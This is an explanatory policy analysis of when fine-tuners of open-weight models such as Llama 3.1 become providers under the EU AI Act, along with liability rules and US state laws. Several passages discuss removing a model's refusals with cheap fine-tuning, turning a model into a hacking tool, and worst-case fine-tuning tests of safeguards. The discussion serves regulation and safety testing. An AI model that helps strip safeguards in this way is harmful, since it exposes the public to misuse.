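The AI Act doesn't specify when somebody who changes a model becomes a provider too. For the Commission, the change has to make a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a difference, it compares the computing used:

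C(modification) > C(original) / 3

If the fine-tuner trains all the parameters of a dense model, 6 × P appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The fine-tuner then exceeds the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

If fine-tuners can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took to train, they use a fallback threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations if that model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't.

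| Llama 3.1 model | Original training (operations) | One-third line | Tokens needed to reach it | Fallback if the original figure were unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²³ | 5 trillion | 3.3 × 10²² |
| 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 5 trillion | 3.3 × 10²² |
| 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 5.2 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

The figures for the two smaller models assume 15 trillion tokens of training. In all three rows, the fallback threshold is stricter than the true one, so a fine-tuner benefits from finding out how the developer trained the model.

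Suppose a company fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B on a billion tokens, a large amount of specialist text. That takes about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations (6 × 405 billion × 1 billion), some 5,000 times fewer than the line. Under the Commission's own assumptions about GPU speed, the company would need about 1,400 GPU hours, compared with seven million to reach the line. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on the clinic's few thousand messages would be around a million times below the line.

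A fine-tuner that counts as a provider takes on the Article 53 duties for its modification only. It must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and training summary cover only the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes the modified model does too. The fine-tuner must then notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties as well, which the guidelines don't explicitly limit to the modification.

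The line applies only to those who modify someone else's model. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model, from the start of pre-training, as work on the same model. The base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 405B are therefore legally one model. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai made by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, would presumably also count as the same model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai would have to keep its risk assessment up to date. Another company could give GLM-5.2 the same hacking practice and have no duties under these rules if it stayed below the line.

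### Cheap changes below the line

The amount of computing used in fine-tuning is a reasonable guide to how much new data a model has been trained on, so it suits the copyright and training-summary duties, which are about data. But it is a poor indicator of changes in safety, because a slight change to the weights can weaken a model's refusals, as happened with the Qwen programming model.

Training on a stronger model's answers widens the gap further. Fine-tuners don't have to count the computing used to train the stronger model toward their own total, so their model can gain skills that took someone else far more computing to produce.

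The Commission defends the threshold partly as fairer than a fixed limit. Fine-tuning on the same data takes more computing on a bigger model, so a fixed limit would catch people who modify large models and miss those who modify small ones. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* also said that many European firms modify existing models and shouldn't bear every obligation for a small change.

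A better argument is that no other compute threshold would separate people who remove a model's refusals from other fine-tuners. A threshold low enough to cover everyone who removes refusals would have to apply to training on a few hundred examples, so it would also cover nearly every harmless fine-tune on Hugging Face. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, would receive thousands of files about models such as booking assistants, but nothing from people who remove refusals in order to do harm.

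The guidelines leave room for exceptions, because the formal test is whether the change is significant, and computing is only "an indicative criterion". A fine-tuner who used little computing to turn a capable model into a specialist hacking tool has arguably changed its systemic risk significantly. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, fine-tuners become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original computing. A company that reads the FAQ will conclude that it has nothing to check below that amount.

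### Testing for other people's changes

If people who make small modifications to a model take on no duties, the rules for models could hold only the original developer responsible. The rules should be clearer about whether the developer must test for the effects of such changes.

One of the Commission's reasons for the one-third threshold is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will alter systemic risk. This suggests that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, and removing a model's refusals is one of the most foreseeable modifications. On that reading, a developer of an open model with systemic risk has to consider what fine-tuning that takes little compute can do to it, as well as test the unmodified weights.

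The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, takes a similar approach. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and telling downstream users about risks, because open weights are hard to monitor after release. Under the code's safety and security chapter, developers should also make their safeguards robust against attacks such as fine-tuning, and account for how they release a model. Worst-case fine-tuning of the kind OpenAI did on gpt-oss is an obvious way to show that safeguards are robust.

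Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it has to prove by other means that it complies with the Act, for example by comparing its own measures with those in the code. The Commission warns companies that don't sign to expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

Even a developer who wants to comply can't tell exactly how much testing the law requires. Any EU measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced, as Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*. A measure is necessary only if no less burdensome one would work equally well, and balanced only if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit. They find that regulators have no established method for applying these conditions to AI evaluations.

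A requirement to test open-weight models with worst-case fine-tuning should pass the test of necessity, because the lighter alternative, testing the model as released, would have badly understated gpt-oss's ability in biology. Balance is harder to judge, because the cost depends on how much training the regulator expects, which could range from a cheap run that removes refusals to a research project that seriously tries to maximise hacking skill.

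A new ban divides responsibility between developers and modifiers in its own way. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the AI Act and, from 2 December 2026, prohibits certain systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems meant for this purpose. It also covers any system that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material "without requiring significant technical modification", if the provider hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent it.

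The regulation doesn't define "significant technical modification" or tie it to the amount of computing used. If an evening of fine-tuning with LoRA counts as one, the provider of an open image generator can rely on ordinary refusals and filters. If it doesn't, the provider needs safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and filtering the training data is the most promising so far. The recital that explains the ban lets regulators consider an open-source release when judging which corrections are reasonable after misuse is discovered.

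### Duties that follow the use

The Act's strictest rules for builders apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those for screening job applicants or, in many cases, those that are part of a medical device. These rules apply regardless of how much the builder has trained the model. A firm that uses unmodified Llama weights in a system for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of that system and has to manage its risks, test it and document it.

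The European Commission's *Article 25* deals with people who take over a system that someone else has already put on the market. They become the provider of a high-risk system if they

- put their own name on a high-risk system,
- substantially modify one, or
- change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

For the third case, suppose a company sells a general office assistant built on Llama, and a bank starts using it to decide who gets a loan. The bank becomes the provider. The original company has to supply documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. Many companies will probably include that statement because it saves them a lot of work.

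Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of the model inside it to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. Suppliers of open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even under an open-source licence. It's hard to see how this will work for weights that anyone can download, since Meta won't negotiate with every hiring start-up that uses Llama. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms, and a standard agreement attached to the download may be the only practical solution.

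Whether the clinic's assistant is high-risk depends largely on its purpose. It is unlikely to be high-risk if the clinic uses it to book appointments, but very likely to be if the clinic uses it to decide which emergency patients to see first, even though the weights are the same.

This part of the Act follows the advice to judge the system, and like that advice it does little about private misuse.

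### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A builder who hasn't received the required documentation can complain to the AI Office.

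For open weights, withdrawal would only stop new downloads from the official page.

Llama 3 is also still in a grace period. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, which include every Llama release. They don't have to retrain these models where that is impossible or disproportionate, but they must disclose and justify any gaps this leaves. Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open came out in 2026, so they have no grace period.

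The European Union has delayed the high-risk rules, including Article 25, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the AI Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The regulation that delayed them also introduced fines for breaking the cooperation rules in Article 25.

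Systems already on the market on those dates are exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A hiring firm therefore has some reason to launch its product before December 2027 and then leave it unchanged. Nobody has yet settled whether fine-tuning the product's model on new data would count as a significant design change.

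### Liability for a modified model

The Commission's one-third line doesn't affect who pays when a model injures someone, because its guidelines don't apply to liability law. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the revised Product Liability Directive, which will cover products that go on the market after that date. The directive treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence.

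Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. Where product-safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand examples could meet that test. A company that sells clinics a medical version of Llama might therefore be liable for a patient's injury even if it doesn't have to give the Commission any paperwork about the model.

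The modifier has a defence if the fault lies in a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. This is fairly easy to show when the modifier replaced a brake or battery. Fine-tuning can change every weight a little, so there may be no unaffected part. The fine-tuner's best evidence would be a record of how the original and fine-tuned models answered the same prompts. If both recommend the same dangerous dose, the fault was probably already in the original model.

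Meta could also be liable as the maker of a defective component. The directive exempts free and open-source software only if its maker develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity, and Meta would find that difficult to argue. Meta also can't rely on the "as is" clause in Llama's licence against an injured patient, because manufacturers can't exclude this liability by contract.

Courts have not yet applied any of this to a language model, so these outcomes are predictions. The directive covers only certain harms to individuals, mainly injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. A hospital that loses money in a cyberattack aided by a modified model could not claim compensation under it.

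### American state laws

US states have gone further than the federal government. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires developers to disclose how they handle severe risks. Chae and colleagues note that it applies mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Llama 3.1 405B falls well below this threshold, which is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

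When a developer fine-tunes an earlier model, SB 53 adds the computing used for the original training to the computing the developer uses. On a literal reading, a small firm that used very little computing to fine-tune an open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations could count as a frontier developer. The consequences would be limited, since only frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a full safety framework. A frontier developer also has to publish a new transparency report when it deploys a substantially modified version of a frontier model.

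The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The legislature and the governor later agreed on changes that brought the act closer to California's law.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, dealt with fine-tuning much more directly. It would have made a fine-tuner the developer of a new regulated model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. That number of operations is 30% of the computing used to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, close to the EU's one-third, but only 7.5% for a model trained with four times as many. A fixed threshold therefore covers more fine-tuners as models grow.

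For fine-tuning below the threshold, SB 1047 would have required the original developer to take reasonable care that neither its model nor other people's derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. This would have given developers a strong reason to run worst-case fine-tuning before releasing weights. It would also have made them responsible for changes they couldn't observe or stop, and supporters of open models objected strongly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and SB 53 has no equivalent duty for derivatives.
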